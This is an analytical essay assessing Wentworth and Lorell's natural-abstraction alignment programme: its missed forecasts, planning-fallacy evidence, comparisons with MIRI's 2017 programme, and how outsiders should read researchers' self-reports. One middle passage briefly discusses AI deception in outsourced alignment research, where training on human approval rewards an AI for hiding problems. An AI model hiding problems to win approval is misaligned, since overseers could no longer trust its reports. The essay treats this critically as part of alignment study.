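No company had shown criticality by October 2026, though Wentworth's faster case allows more than another year for it. His median guess that reasoning models won't reach criticality may still be right. But the models have become useful enough for research that his description of the excitement as "very overblown" looks considerably less accurate than it did.

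### Whether AGI needs another big advance

In 2022 Wentworth gave only about a 5–10% chance that someone would reach AGI within five years by connecting many GPT-style models so that they became more intelligent by talking to each other. This was the main route he saw to AGI in that time without another advance as big as the transformer. He also expected a new kind of system to arrive well before anyone reached human-level AI by making existing ones bigger.

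He said that no such advance had come by the end of 2024, which meant longer timelines under his 2022 rule. His slower estimate of about ten years fits that rule because it matches his 2021 median, which was already based on a slower world. But reasoning models were a new reason for him to take the fast case seriously.

Even if he is right that AGI needs another advance, that advance may not be far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one simple version, if *a* years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting at least *r* more is *a*/(*a* + *r*). Transformers are nine years old, so the median wait is nine more years. The chance of waiting at least three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes sooner.

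At the end of 2024, transformers were seven years old, so the same rule gives a median wait of seven years. Wentworth had noted that transformer models took two or three years to become impressive. Adding that time to the wait gives nine or ten years, very close to his estimate. His slower timeline was therefore reasonable if AGI needs another advance. However, the rule depends on very few past examples and leaves a good chance of a much earlier date.

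### The AI winter that didn't come

Wentworth thought an AI winter was likely by about the end of 2025 if the excitement about reasoning models was overblown. Almost two years after the forecast, neither funding nor interest has collapsed.

Transformer also expected trouble. Its *Nine AI predictions for 2026* called a crash "highly likely", because OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualised revenue. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the four biggest technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77% in a year. Share prices could still crash, but that would become an AI winter only if funding and interest dried up too.

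Wentworth's forecast was conditional, so the absence of a winter doesn't make it false. If reasoning models are on the way to criticality, his condition never held and the forecast can't be assessed. But he also thought the condition probably did hold, and the absence of a winter counts against that belief and the forecast taken together.

Suppose, for illustration, that "median guess" meant a 60% chance that the excitement was overblown, that "likely" meant a 70% chance of a winter if it was, and that no winter would come otherwise. Then there was an 18% chance of overblown excitement without a winter (0.6 × 0.3) and a 40% chance that the excitement was justified. Once the deadline passes without a winter, the chance that the excitement was overblown falls from 60% to 18/58, or about 31%.

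Someone who still thinks the excitement was overblown can avoid this conclusion by dropping the claim that an AI winter would soon follow. A model that can't improve itself may still be worth paying for, and its revenue can keep the industry going for years. But then Wentworth was wrong about how the industry would react, even if he was right about the models.

He had already wrongly predicted an AI winter around 2014 or 2015, when he told a professor that deep learning looked like earlier waves of AI hype and would eventually end the same way. He later judged that he had been basically right until transformers arrived, before the excitement had died down. In 2021 he wrote that another winter wouldn't shock him, but that the thinking behind such predictions had lost a lot of credibility, which gave him good reason to discount it in 2024.

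### How much work is left

When Wentworth gave up on a paradigm, he also lost much of the help he had been counting on. He and Lorell now assumed they would do more of the work themselves, with a smaller group contributing to narrower projects. That made the three- to fourfold speed-up they wanted even more important.

If progress scales with output, the work left is the required speed-up multiplied by the years available. At the estimated speed-up of three to four times, a reader who assumes ten years are available would conclude that 30 to 40 years of work remain at the 2024 pace. If the researchers had three years in mind, 9 to 12 years of work remain. But if 30 to 40 years of work remain and only three years are available, they need to work 10 to 13 times faster than in 2024.

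| Years available | Work left at the 2024 pace, if a 3–4 times speed-up is enough | Speed-up needed, if 30–40 years of work are left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30–40 years | 3–4 times |
| 5 | 15–20 years | 6–8 times |
| 3 | 9–12 years | 10–13 times |

The required speed-up also grows for as long as the pace stays the same. After two of the ten years at the original pace, 28 to 38 years of work would be left for the remaining eight, so Wentworth and Lorell would have to work 3.5 to 4.75 times as fast. Outsiders can't tell whether they have sped up.

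These numbers give only a rough sense of scale. Research on concepts doesn't progress smoothly, and the right idea might save ten years or never come. Wentworth hoped that steady feedback from a working product would help speed up the research, but he and Lorell haven't announced a product since the image editor failed.

### What AI assistance could change

If an AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total speed-up. If a third of the work must be done at human speed, the total speed-up can't exceed threefold, however fast the AI does everything else. A tenfold speed-up requires the share done at human speed to be at most a tenth.

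Wentworth wrote in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that he and Lorell spend the large majority of their time theorising and talking through test cases, such as how to describe a moving solid object as connected particles or as a grid. Writing code for a simple model takes days. If theory takes 80% of their time, an AI that did everything else instantly would make them only 1.25 times as productive.

So AI would have to help with the theory. It could look for counterexamples, test definitions on simple systems and check proofs. It might have caught the mistake in the maximum-entropy proof before Wentworth planned a paper around it. A computer can verify a formal proof even if no one trusts the AI that wrote it. But no proof can show that a definition captures what people mean by "tree", and much of the difficulty has been finding the right definitions.

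Wentworth argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that human understanding would remain the limit. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The client knows too little to see that the request makes no sense. Such a client also can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud. The client may accept bad work that looks right, and trying again doesn't help if nobody notices the failure.

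In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's internals, sees that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. But the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, so its answer doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. In the 2023 plan, he added that training on human approval makes matters worse, because it rewards an AI for hiding problems. He and Lorell still held the general view at the end of 2025, when they wrote in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that people would need enough understanding to tell "slop" from progress.

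One reviewer objected that checking an idea is usually easier than producing one. The reviewer argued that if people couldn't recognise a good solution, even a human who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is a strong objection to the view that outsourcing alignment research to AI is hopeless, but Wentworth makes the more modest claim that partial understanding already helps and that improving it is the best way to get more out of AI. The reviewer also thought outsourcing would need a very cautious developer and safeguards against deception that nobody yet knows how to build.

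*Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly hopeful about automating the kinds of alignment research that resemble other sciences, partly because companies will want to find ways to evaluate AI's scientific work anyway. It is less hopeful about work that resembles philosophy, which is harder to evaluate. Natural abstraction research includes both kinds, so AI could probably help more with its proofs and experiments than with choosing its concepts.

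Some forecasters expect AI to do most alignment research in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the underlying assumption that alignment research will speed up along with AI's capabilities. To fit 30 to 40 years of work into 12 months, research would have to go 30 to 40 times faster, so at most about 3% of the work could stay at human speed.

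## What outsiders can infer from researchers' forecasts of their own work

People often finish their own projects later than they expected, even when they know most of their earlier projects ran late. Wentworth lowered his public odds to allow for this planning fallacy, but he had to guess by how much. Studies of everyday projects give a rough idea of the usual error, but other attempts at alignment research suggest the error can be much larger.

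### How wrong people are about their own projects

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted as accurately as possible when they would submit. They also predicted the date if everything went as well as it could, and the date if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

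On average, the students expected to need 33.9 more days and took 55.5, which is 64% longer. Only 30% finished within their own best estimate. Their worst-case guesses averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within their own worst-case guess.

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true delay was longer. If two semesters is about 240 days, including those four raises the average to at least 75 days.

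The estimates were still useful, because students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). So an outsider shouldn't ignore an insider's estimate. But that correlation comes from comparing many people doing the same kind of work, and there is only one natural abstraction programme with a forecast like Wentworth's.

In a second study, 101 students predicted when they would finish tasks planned for the coming week. Academic projects took 10.7 days instead of the expected 5.8. The students had been 74% sure of meeting their predictions for these projects, but they met 37% of them. Students who had been told that the researchers would check their predictions against the results were just as optimistic as the others. Publishing a forecast therefore probably doesn't make it more accurate, but it lets other people correct it.

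Another group of students thought aloud while they made their predictions. About 71% of what they said concerned their plans for the task, 7% their past experience, and only 3% things that might go wrong. When they explained why an earlier project had run late, they blamed temporary outside causes more than they did when explaining a friend's delay.

Outsiders also misjudge how long work will take. In the last study, 123 students each predicted when someone else would finish a computer assignment. The people doing the assignment expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers guessed 8.5. The observers were no more accurate, because they overestimated the time. A reader who doubles every time estimate in Wentworth's plans could easily overestimate too.

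Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, found the same bias among 125 adults who completed projects of their own. The participants expected to finish 3.25 days before their deadlines but finished 2.15 days before. However, their estimates of the hours of work were almost exactly right on average, at 17.4 predicted and 17.3 actual.

Conferences and training delayed Wentworth's algorithms in the same way, but he also misjudged the work itself because he lacked the theory it depended on. Bathroom renovations rarely have this problem, because the parts and methods they need already exist.

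Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, reviewed many studies and found about as much overestimation of working time as underestimation, so the planning fallacy is not universal. The typical error was 20–30%. Small software tasks often took less time than expected, but software projects of at least 100 hours had a median overrun of about 20%, with large errors mainly when people had little experience of similar work.

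They also point out a selection effect. People are more likely to start a project if they think it will be quick, so the projects that get started tend to have optimistic estimates. Research probably works the same way. Someone who thought in 2021 that Wentworth's plan would take 40 years would have been less likely to spend the next five years on it.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting is a way to correct for this. The forecaster takes a set of similar past projects, called a reference class, and compares how long they took with how long they were forecast to take. The forecaster then assumes that the new project will behave like a typical one of them.

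Suppose planners forecast that a new tram line will take four years. Of 20 earlier lines, 10 took at most 1.3 times as long as forecast, and 16 took at most 1.8 times as long. The planners should give themselves a 50% chance of finishing within 5.2 years and an 80% chance of finishing within 7.2. They don't need to predict what will go wrong, because the earlier overruns already include delays from strikes, floods and missing parts. These figures are invented, but Wiese and colleagues cite evidence that the method has reduced overruns on large construction projects.

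Yudkowsky recommends the same approach in *Planning Fallacy*, but only for people whose work broadly resembles a set of earlier projects. He tells them to ask how long those projects took, ignore whatever makes their own project special, and believe the answer even though it will sound "hideously long".

In three experiments, *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* tested whether learning how long an earlier task took helps people predict how long a new one will take. The information reduced their errors only when the two tasks were the same. Wiese and colleagues also caution that people can readily identify comparable projects only in "relatively rare" cases.

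Open-ended theory lacks a good reference class. Nobody has agreed on what would make a theory of abstraction finished, whereas a tram line is finished when it carries passengers. Many research programmes also fade away without anyone recording an end date, so outsiders can't find out how often they run late, as planners can with tram lines. A reference class made up only of finished theories would leave out the worst outcomes, just as the thesis averages left out the four students who hadn't submitted.

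The choice of reference class can also determine the forecast. An optimist might compare Wentworth's programme to information theory, much of which Claude Shannon set out in a single paper in 1948, while a pessimist might compare it to theories of consciousness. Both comparisons are defensible, but they lead to very different forecasts. Without a clearly suitable class, the best an outsider can do is look at several imperfect comparisons and work out what each has in common with the programme.

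### MIRI's research directions of 2017

The closest comparison is a programme of new research directions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began exploring in 2017 (MIRI, 2017). MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) said that the aim was deconfusion and that its researchers would now keep their results private by default. They wanted new foundations for AI whose thinking people could follow. Soares later wrote that the part he was most excited about tried to avoid gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

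In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" on this work but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main focus. Some staff moved to other work, some left, and some kept trying to rescue the project.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome as "less concrete progress than we expected". But MIRI didn't say in either document how much progress it had expected, so outsiders know that its leaders were disappointed but not how far progress fell short of their expectations.

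MIRI's budget forecast is much easier to grade than its research forecasts. It predicted spending of $6.4–7.4 million in 2020, with a best guess of $6.8 million. It later expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, about 9% above the best guess, in a year when the pandemic forced it to relocate staff. It could forecast its spending fairly well and still badly misjudge its research, so skill at planning doesn't carry over to forecasting open-ended theory.

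In MIRI's programme, as in Wentworth's, a small group of theorists tried to clear up basic confusions before AGI arrived. Both programmes had to produce something that would eventually work in practice, and both relied heavily on the judgement of a few people. MIRI had far more money, although its budget also paid for much else.

But MIRI was looking for a new way to build AI, while Wentworth wants to understand the concepts that any capable mind would use. He can test parts of his theory on existing neural networks. Outside mathematicians also found mistakes in his work, but they couldn't check most of MIRI's because it was secret.

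MIRI's failure also depended on its view of AI timelines. Soares wrote that MIRI lost hope partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might come. With another 50 years, it might have carried on. A programme can therefore fail because its researchers come to expect AGI sooner, even if the research goes no worse than before. By 2024, MIRI thought policy and communications were likely a higher priority than research (MIRI 2024).

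### OpenAI's four-year goal and famous conjectures

OpenAI made a much more specific forecast in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, a deadline that falls in July 2027. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it ten months after setting it up.

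This is a poor scientific comparison because the team planned to automate alignment research using a great deal of computing power, which is close to the opposite of Wentworth's approach. The team also broke up long before it could have run out of ideas, so its end is weak evidence of how hard the problem was.

It does show that the people doing the work may stop, a risk that an estimate based on the remaining technical steps will miss. That risk is at least as serious for Wentworth's programme, which mostly depends on two people. An outsider should allow for some chance that one of them leaves, falls ill, runs out of money or decides that another problem matters more.

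Mathematical conjectures seem closer to Wentworth's work, since his plans depend on proving theorems. Some have stayed open for decades or centuries. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. Henri Poincaré posed his question about the shape of three-dimensional spaces in 1904, and Grigori Perelman published his solution in 2002 and 2003.

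These waits of about 357 and 99 years aren't a fair sample. A conjecture that somebody proves within a month rarely becomes famous, so a list of famous conjectures greatly exaggerates the usual wait.

In another way, the comparison is too kind to Wentworth. Fermat's claim fits on one line, and every mathematician who worked on it knew exactly what to prove. The grand theorem Wentworth wants has no statement yet. These dates measure the time from statement to proof, and researchers must find the right statement before that period can begin.

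### Did Wentworth have good reason to expect faster progress?

In *The Plan*, Wentworth discounted MIRI's slow progress because he thought it had asked slightly wrong questions. He expected his own, more general theory of agents to be easier to find, because researchers could use data from biology, economics and machine learning. For example, some MIRI researchers started with an agent that reasons by proving theorems, which nobody would do if they were trying to understand how an E. coli bacterium makes decisions.

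He criticised MIRI but wrote that it was still the best organisation at this sort of work. He added that his criticisms didn't apply equally to everyone there, and that its agent foundations team had started to think more like him.

A difference like this justifies setting a comparison aside only if it removes whatever made the earlier work slow. A year before Wentworth's post, Soares had written that he didn't know why the 2017 programme had failed. He listed three possible causes: mistakes in execution, the inherent difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. Wentworth's argument addresses the flaws in theory, but if the real cause was the difficulty of the subject, he faced the same problem.

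His examples also came from MIRI's older work on agent foundations, and might explain why that work was slow. But the 2017 programme was a separate attempt by researchers who had already decided to try something new. Soares recalled that they "had various reasons to hope this could work". The failed programme and Wentworth's therefore both had a good argument for why they would turn out differently from earlier work.

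The claim that a general theory is easier is open to doubt. A theory of bacteria, markets and neural networks can draw on more data, but it also has to be right about all of them. Wentworth has so far made little visible use of the extra data. His known attempts to apply the theory used simulations, image networks and fluids, not data from biology or economics.

Natural latents don't prove Wentworth right, though he and Lorell had a sound new definition within about two years. An interesting new framework is evidence of talent, but outsiders can't infer from it whether the larger plan will succeed. MIRI's researchers also produced new mathematics while their main programme was failing. In 2020, Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a way to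 reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you are considering. MIRI called these its most interesting public work of the year.

Wentworth's reasons justified expecting somewhat better results than MIRI got, but they didn't justify leaving MIRI out of the forecast. He could have kept the comparison and written down in advance what his better questions should lead to, such as a result, by a certain date, that MIRI's approach couldn't have produced. Readers could then have checked whether the difference in questions mattered as much as he thought.

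### What a self-assessment is worth

Researchers know things about their work that nobody else does, such as which experiments they never wrote up and whether an idea is partly developed or only a vague hope. Because MIRI kept most of its research private, only its own staff could report that the 2017 programme had failed. Outsiders would have had to guess from the lack of papers.

But researchers also choose what counts as success, when to report and what to leave out. They can do this without dishonesty, as Wentworth did when he changed the standard for the digit network.

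Researchers' reports of failure are stronger evidence than their reports of good progress. Researchers have reasons to report good progress whether or not their work is going well, because they want funding and colleagues and usually believe in what they are doing. They have little reason to announce that their work has failed when it is going well.

Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of being on track, and researchers make each report about it with the illustrative probabilities below. The last column gives the chance an outsider should assign to its being on track after hearing each report.

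| What the researcher reports | Chance of this report if on track | Chance of this report if off track | Updated chance that it is on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good progress | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Nothing definite | 8% | 20% | 29% |
| Failure | 2% | 20% | 9% |

The good report raises the estimate from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)), while the admission lowers it to 9%. Whatever the exact figures, a report is strong evidence only when it would be unlikely if false, and admissions of failure usually meet that condition more easily than claims of success.

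Admissions that are harder for a researcher to make deserve more weight. It is easy to say that you went to too many conferences, because that doesn't cast doubt on your theory. A researcher may also play down early results so that later ones look better, or announce a failure mainly to explain a change of plan. It was harder for Wentworth to describe the image editor as a major mistake, because he was criticising his own judgement about the programme's main practical project.

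In his 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth admitted that the algorithms hadn't arrived, and nobody has since had reason to doubt that. He also wrote that theory had "zoomed along surprisingly quickly" and that every week or two he had an interesting new idea for using the maximum-entropy proof, but he soon had to abandon that proof.

This example shows why a feeling of progress is weak evidence. Having a new idea for using the proof every fortnight must have felt like being on the right track. But someone can have just as many ideas about a false theorem, and perhaps more, because a false theorem seems to allow things that are impossible.

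A better sign of progress is that an idea passes a test it would probably have failed if it were wrong. For the proof, the test could have been a determined search for a small network that broke its key claim. For a theory of concepts, the researcher could list the variables that a network should contain before looking inside it.

In the 2022 update, Wentworth also discussed how neural networks sometimes start to generalise suddenly, long after they have memorised their training data. He suspected that this was a phase change like those in physics, and warned that the hypothesis could easily "go out the window in another few weeks". The warning helped readers see how uncertain he was, but it would have been more useful if he had also named an observation that would make him drop the idea.

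### Why candour shouldn't count against researchers

If outsiders mark down everyone who admits a failure, researchers will admit fewer failures, and their good reports will become less informative. In the example above, suppose the off-track researchers who would have admitted failure learn that they would lose their funding for it, and report good progress instead. The chance of a good report from an off-track programme then rises from 60% to 80%, and a good report raises the outsider's estimate only from 50% to 53%.

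Outsiders should judge the project and the researcher separately. When a researcher admits a failure, outsiders should consider the project less likely to succeed but trust the researcher's later reports more. Funders can stop paying for a failed line of work and still support the researcher who reported the failure.

Outsiders can also be misled by comparing Wentworth with researchers who publish no forecasts. His misses are visible because he published dates, and a group that published none may have missed just as many private forecasts. In the table, saying nothing definite also lowers the estimate, from 50% to 29%. Readers who treat silence as neutral reward researchers for hiding information that would help to judge them.

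How much a researcher risks by being candid depends on their financial position. By the time MIRI announced that its programme had failed, it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and about $2 million from other donors. It decided not to hold a formal fundraiser until its plans were more solid. An independent researcher who relies on small grants has much less protection, and may need to ask for money in the same month that an experiment fails.

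Wentworth seems to have gained some respect for his openness. One reviewer of the 2022 update wrote that annual reflections by someone working full-time on an approach they believed in had been "sorely lacking".

### Widening an eight-year estimate

An outsider who wants to use Wentworth's private estimate of eight years, made in December 2021, has to decide how much to lengthen it. Some professionals routinely lengthen their own estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a software developer whose gut feeling was 40 hours but who planned for 60, because he knew such guesses were typically about 50% too low. A carpenter they knew worked out a time he was sure not to exceed, then doubled it. When they wrote, researchers had not yet tested how well this kind of correction works.

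The table below applies the same idea to the eight years. The first multiplier comes from the software projects and the second from the student theses. The third is a guess for a new theory that runs into serious trouble. None of them comes from research like Wentworth's, and the weights are also only illustrative.

| Case | Multiplier | Total time | Finished by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like a large software project | 1.2 | 9.6 years | Mid-2031 | 20% |
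| Like a student thesis | 1.64 | 13.1 years | Early 2035 | 30% |
| Serious theoretical trouble | 3 | 24 years | End of 2045 | 20% |
| Never finished | – | – | – | 30% |

With these weights, the plan has a 20% chance of being finished by the end of 2031 and a 50% chance by the end of 2036, the start and end of the window for Wentworth's median AGI estimate. Because the plan has to be finished before AGI arrives, his "better than 50%" would be too high unless AGI was likely to arrive after 2036.

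The answer depends heavily on the chance of never finishing, which neither the theses nor the software projects help to estimate. Someone who takes MIRI's failure more seriously might raise that chance to 60% and shrink the other weights in proportion, which lowers the chance of finishing to 11% by the end of 2031 and 29% by the end of 2036. Someone persuaded by Wentworth's reasons for expecting faster progress might lower the chance of never finishing to 10%, which gives 26% and 64% for the same dates.

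Doubling the estimate to 16 years would hide this disagreement. It gives a single date, the end of 2037, which looks cautious but assumes that the work will eventually succeed. For open-ended research, an outsider should estimate the chance of success separately from the time it would take.

Outsiders can now use the programme's own results, which are better evidence than student theses. Wentworth expected the core concepts to take three years, but they were still unfinished after four, at the end of 2025. That stage had already taken 1.33 times as long as he expected, so the smallest multiplier in the table was too low for it. If the whole plan runs over by the same proportion, it will take 10.7 years and finish in the second half of 2032. Both figures are lower limits, because they treat the core concepts as finished on the last day of 2025.

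## Ordinary uncertainty, intractability or useful redirection

Wentworth's missed and revised forecasts have at least three possible explanations. He and Lorell may have a workable approach whose timing is hard to predict, the problem may be too hard for them, or they may have changed direction for good reasons. Any of these explanations is easy to stretch to fit whatever happens, so each needs to rule out some outcomes.

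If ordinary uncertainty caused the delays, they should vary in size, a few results should come earlier than forecast, and results should keep coming. This explanation fails if results stop coming, or if the researchers succeed at one kind of work and keep failing at another.

For the purposes of alignment, the problem is intractable if a handful of people can't solve it before AGI arrives, even if someone could solve it later. If so, each piece they solve should expose problems at least as large, and practical tests should keep failing however much experience they gain. A method that worked on one real network and then carried over easily to others would be strong evidence against intractability.

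If the redirection was useful, people should be able to agree more easily on whether the new questions have been answered than they could with the old ones. The researchers should also be reusing their earlier results. If they start again from nothing, or replace a question that has a checkable answer with one that doesn't, the redirection was not useful.

### Early theorems and missing tools

Ordinary uncertainty fits the theoretical work quite well. Wentworth and Lorell had natural latents about a year before Wentworth's private deadline for the core concepts. At the end of 2024, he wrote that their results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. Smaller results that year included a simplified theorem of the kind economists and philosophers use to justify treating rational agents as maximising expected utility.

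Ordinary uncertainty fits the practical work less well. Apart from the linear network of 2021, six attempts to apply the theory have a known outcome, and none was a clear success. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six would fail less than 2% of the time, compared with about 26% of the time if each had a 20% chance. The attempts shared some ideas and methods, so six failures are less surprising than if they had been independent. Even so, the results give anyone who had put the chance of success near 50% reason to lower that estimate.

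Wentworth can reply that he expected this. In *The Plan*, he wrote that only the first few applications are very hard, and his private deadline for crossing the theory-practice gap isn't until December 2029. But his claim about the first few applications would be wrong if someone got the theory to work on one network and every other network then needed its own new theory.

He also wrote that if a theory doesn't work in practice, "then we're still confused". By that standard, the early theorems don't yet show that he and Lorell have understood abstraction.

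### Is a general theory of concepts too much to ask for?

Several readers of the 2025 update to *The Plan* doubted that the theory was on course. One compared its progress with the three- to fourfold productivity gain the researchers had said they needed. He couldn't see enough progress to justify how close they seemed to think they were.

He blamed their jump from a few examples to a general theory, and cited the philosopher Francis Bacon, who told scientists to reach general laws gradually, through intermediate ones. On this view, someone who wants to understand concepts should study particular words in detail, then groups of similar words, and generalise slowly. The reader had tried sorting concepts into types himself and thought even that attempt was too abstract.

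Another reader agreed and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. A strong economy depends on many separate ideas, and good concepts may depend on as many features of a mind. This reader guessed that 10,000 people in history had each added at least as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. They could be persuaded that the number was 1,000, but not 100. If that many contributions have left most of the work undone, another of the same size is unlikely to bring a complete theory close.

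The number is only an impression, and the reader admitted to giving few arguments. The critic who had cited Bacon thought 10,000 was far too high. Both still rated Wentworth highly. One ranked him third among thinkers on the philosophy of alignment, and the other thought he was very likely in the top ten for publicly shown understanding of alignment.

The comparison with an economy is a more serious objection, because it would apply however talented the researchers were. But general theories sometimes work. Claude Shannon's information theory applies to any message, and he developed it without studying English word by word. Nobody knows yet whether a general theory can work for concepts as it does for information.

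Neither Wentworth nor Lorell seems to have answered these criticisms in the comments. Wentworth had addressed a related worry in the 2023 version of *The Plan*, that the world has "fractal complexity", with more mess at every level and no tidy units to find. He used to believe this, and once told a professor that people shouldn't expect to understand evolved organisms. He changed his mind after reading Uri Alon's textbook on systems biology, which describes how genes switch each other on and off in networks that look nothing like random wiring and contain many patterns people can understand.

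Wentworth also gave a mathematical reason to accept approximate definitions of concepts. If an AI picks the plan with the highest score, and every score is within 3 points of the plan's true value, the plan it picks can be at most 6 points worse than the best one. This is because the chosen plan's score can be at most 3 points too high and the best plan's score at most 3 points too low. The danger comes from scores that are very wrong in some unusual case.

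These are good reasons not to give up in advance. However, Wentworth also thinks that when a system looks hopelessly complicated, the person modelling it has usually chosen the wrong concepts. That may often be true, but he could say it about any failure. To test it fairly, researchers would need cases where they already have the right concepts. In the methanol example, chemists know about the molecules and the forces between them but still need a simulation to get the freezing point right.

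Bacon's complaint is only partly fair to the researchers' daily work. They discuss four different descriptions of the same moving solid object. They have also tried ideas in small simulations, including grids of magnets and chemical reactions that spread through space. This is the patient work on particular cases that the reader wanted, though all the cases are physical systems rather than words. The researchers mention these simulations in the 2023 plan but give no results.

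### When one solution exposes the next problem

The reader who made the comparison with an economy also doubted that a finished theory would be enough, because researchers who found a good goal among an AI's concepts would still have to make the AI pursue it. The reader imagined trying to edit a person's brain so that they would prove the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem about prime numbers), print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life. This goal is much simpler than human values, but the edit seems extraordinarily hard because a person's values are spread through habits, principles, drives and relationships.

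Someone else answered that people can easily imagine having a different goal and can plan for it almost as well as for their real goals. People also solve hard problems by splitting them into smaller ones, so the same mental process must be able to work towards many different goals. An engineer who could access that process might be able to redirect it.

The critic accepted this for about ten minutes of thought but not for a lifetime. Suppose an engineer edits a clever person on a desert island so that they spend 50 years on one problem in number theory. The person will eventually wonder why they are doing it. An edit that stopped them wondering would probably also stop them asking the open-ended questions that good mathematics needs. After a few hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, if people could accept losing about nine-tenths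 of the effort.

This exchange is relevant to intractability because even a complete theory of abstraction would leave the editing problem unsolved. If AIs lack a search process that engineers can redirect, the theory might give people excellent tools for reading an AI's mind but not for changing its goals.

Doubts about the size of the task predate the 2025 update. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* (2023) is a dialogue between Wentworth, Lorell and the forum user habryka. In it, habryka joked that related work by the theorist Paul Christiano meant aligning an AI by first formalising "all of epistemology", the theory of knowledge. He liked the goal but didn't expect anyone to reach it within a few years.

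The researchers hoped that products would give them better feedback than other people's comments, but they learned little from the image editor, so the written criticism still matters.

The best numerical evidence for intractability is that the estimated work left grew from about seven years in 2022 to perhaps 30 to 40 years in 2024, by one reader's interpretation. If the researchers were merely slow, the estimate should have shrunk, but less quickly than they planned. Part of the increase came from losing help they had expected from the field, so not all of it reflects a harder problem.

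### Changing the plan without changing the work

In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, Wentworth contrasts his own planning with that of a high-school student who wants to be a doctor. The student knows the steps, from college to medical school to residency, and can try to complete each one. Nobody knows the steps in alignment, so Wentworth works on robust bottlenecks instead. Even the student might benefit from this approach. If they fail the entrance exam or find that they dislike medicine, they will be glad they studied something useful outside medicine.

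His switch from human values towards corrigibility is the clearest test of this idea. He became slightly less interested in what form human values take and slightly more interested in the mechanisms minds use to pursue them. He wrote in the 2022 update to *The Plan* that the switch hadn't changed his day-to-day research. If he had spent the year on a detailed theory of human values, he might have had to throw much of it away.

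An older experiment is an even better example of useful redirection. Some years before the 2023 plan, Wentworth tried to find a simple probabilistic model of the world inside a set of equations for how E. coli bacteria swim towards food. The calculation was extremely unstable because the definition he used allowed far too many answers. He concluded that the definition left out something people take for granted, and suggested that the variables in a creature's model have to correspond to things in its surroundings. This raised the question of what that correspondence consists of, which is a question about abstraction and more precise than the one he started with.

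Useful redirection explains some of the programme's failures much better than others. Wentworth learned from the failed bacteria experiment what kind of condition was missing from his definition, but he and Lorell got no such clue from the failed image editor.

### Could the bottleneck claim excuse any outcome?

A critic could object that whatever happens to the plan, Wentworth can say that abstraction was the real target all along. His amplifier example doesn't answer this objection, because he chose it knowing the outcome. He thinks good measurements in 1940 might have drawn attention to pure silicon and to the surfaces between materials, both of which turned out to be crucial. Naming the bottlenecks in several young fields today and checking them in 20 years would be more convincing.

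The claim could still be wrong, and Wentworth suggested one way to test it. He wrote that if a bottleneck is robust, more people should converge on it as they make progress on different agendas. He counted the overlap among theorists in 2022 as evidence for this, but most of the field has not converged since.

Wentworth later explained the lack of convergence by arguing that researchers drift towards easy problems. If he is right, convergence was a poor test from the start, because researchers might avoid a real bottleneck and work on a false one instead. Convergence would therefore have been weak evidence in his favour if it had happened.

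The claim would also be weakened if, for example, an interpretability team reliably found the concept "tree" in several very different networks and showed that it held up in unfamiliar situations, without ever using a theory of natural abstraction. The theory then wouldn't have been a bottleneck for interpretability. Today's image-editing tools don't go nearly that far.

Wentworth's claim that nobody can get past the bottleneck without understanding abstraction is testable only if it is about his kind of theoretical work, such as natural latents. In the 2023 plan, he describes working out which structures in a network to treat as units as a central question of "understanding abstraction". On that definition, he could reply that anyone who succeeds at interpretability has helped to solve abstraction, and no result could count against the claim.

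In 2021, Wentworth expected progress on abstraction to unblock a list of questions, plus others he hadn't thought of yet. One commenter on the 2022 update to *The Plan* went further and wrote that solving abstraction would solve interpretability, corrigibility, value alignment and shard theory (the idea that values form as a collection of drives, each active in certain situations). Another asked how it would solve shard theory. In 2023, Wentworth estimated that 60–80% of philosophy consists of making intuitive concepts precise.

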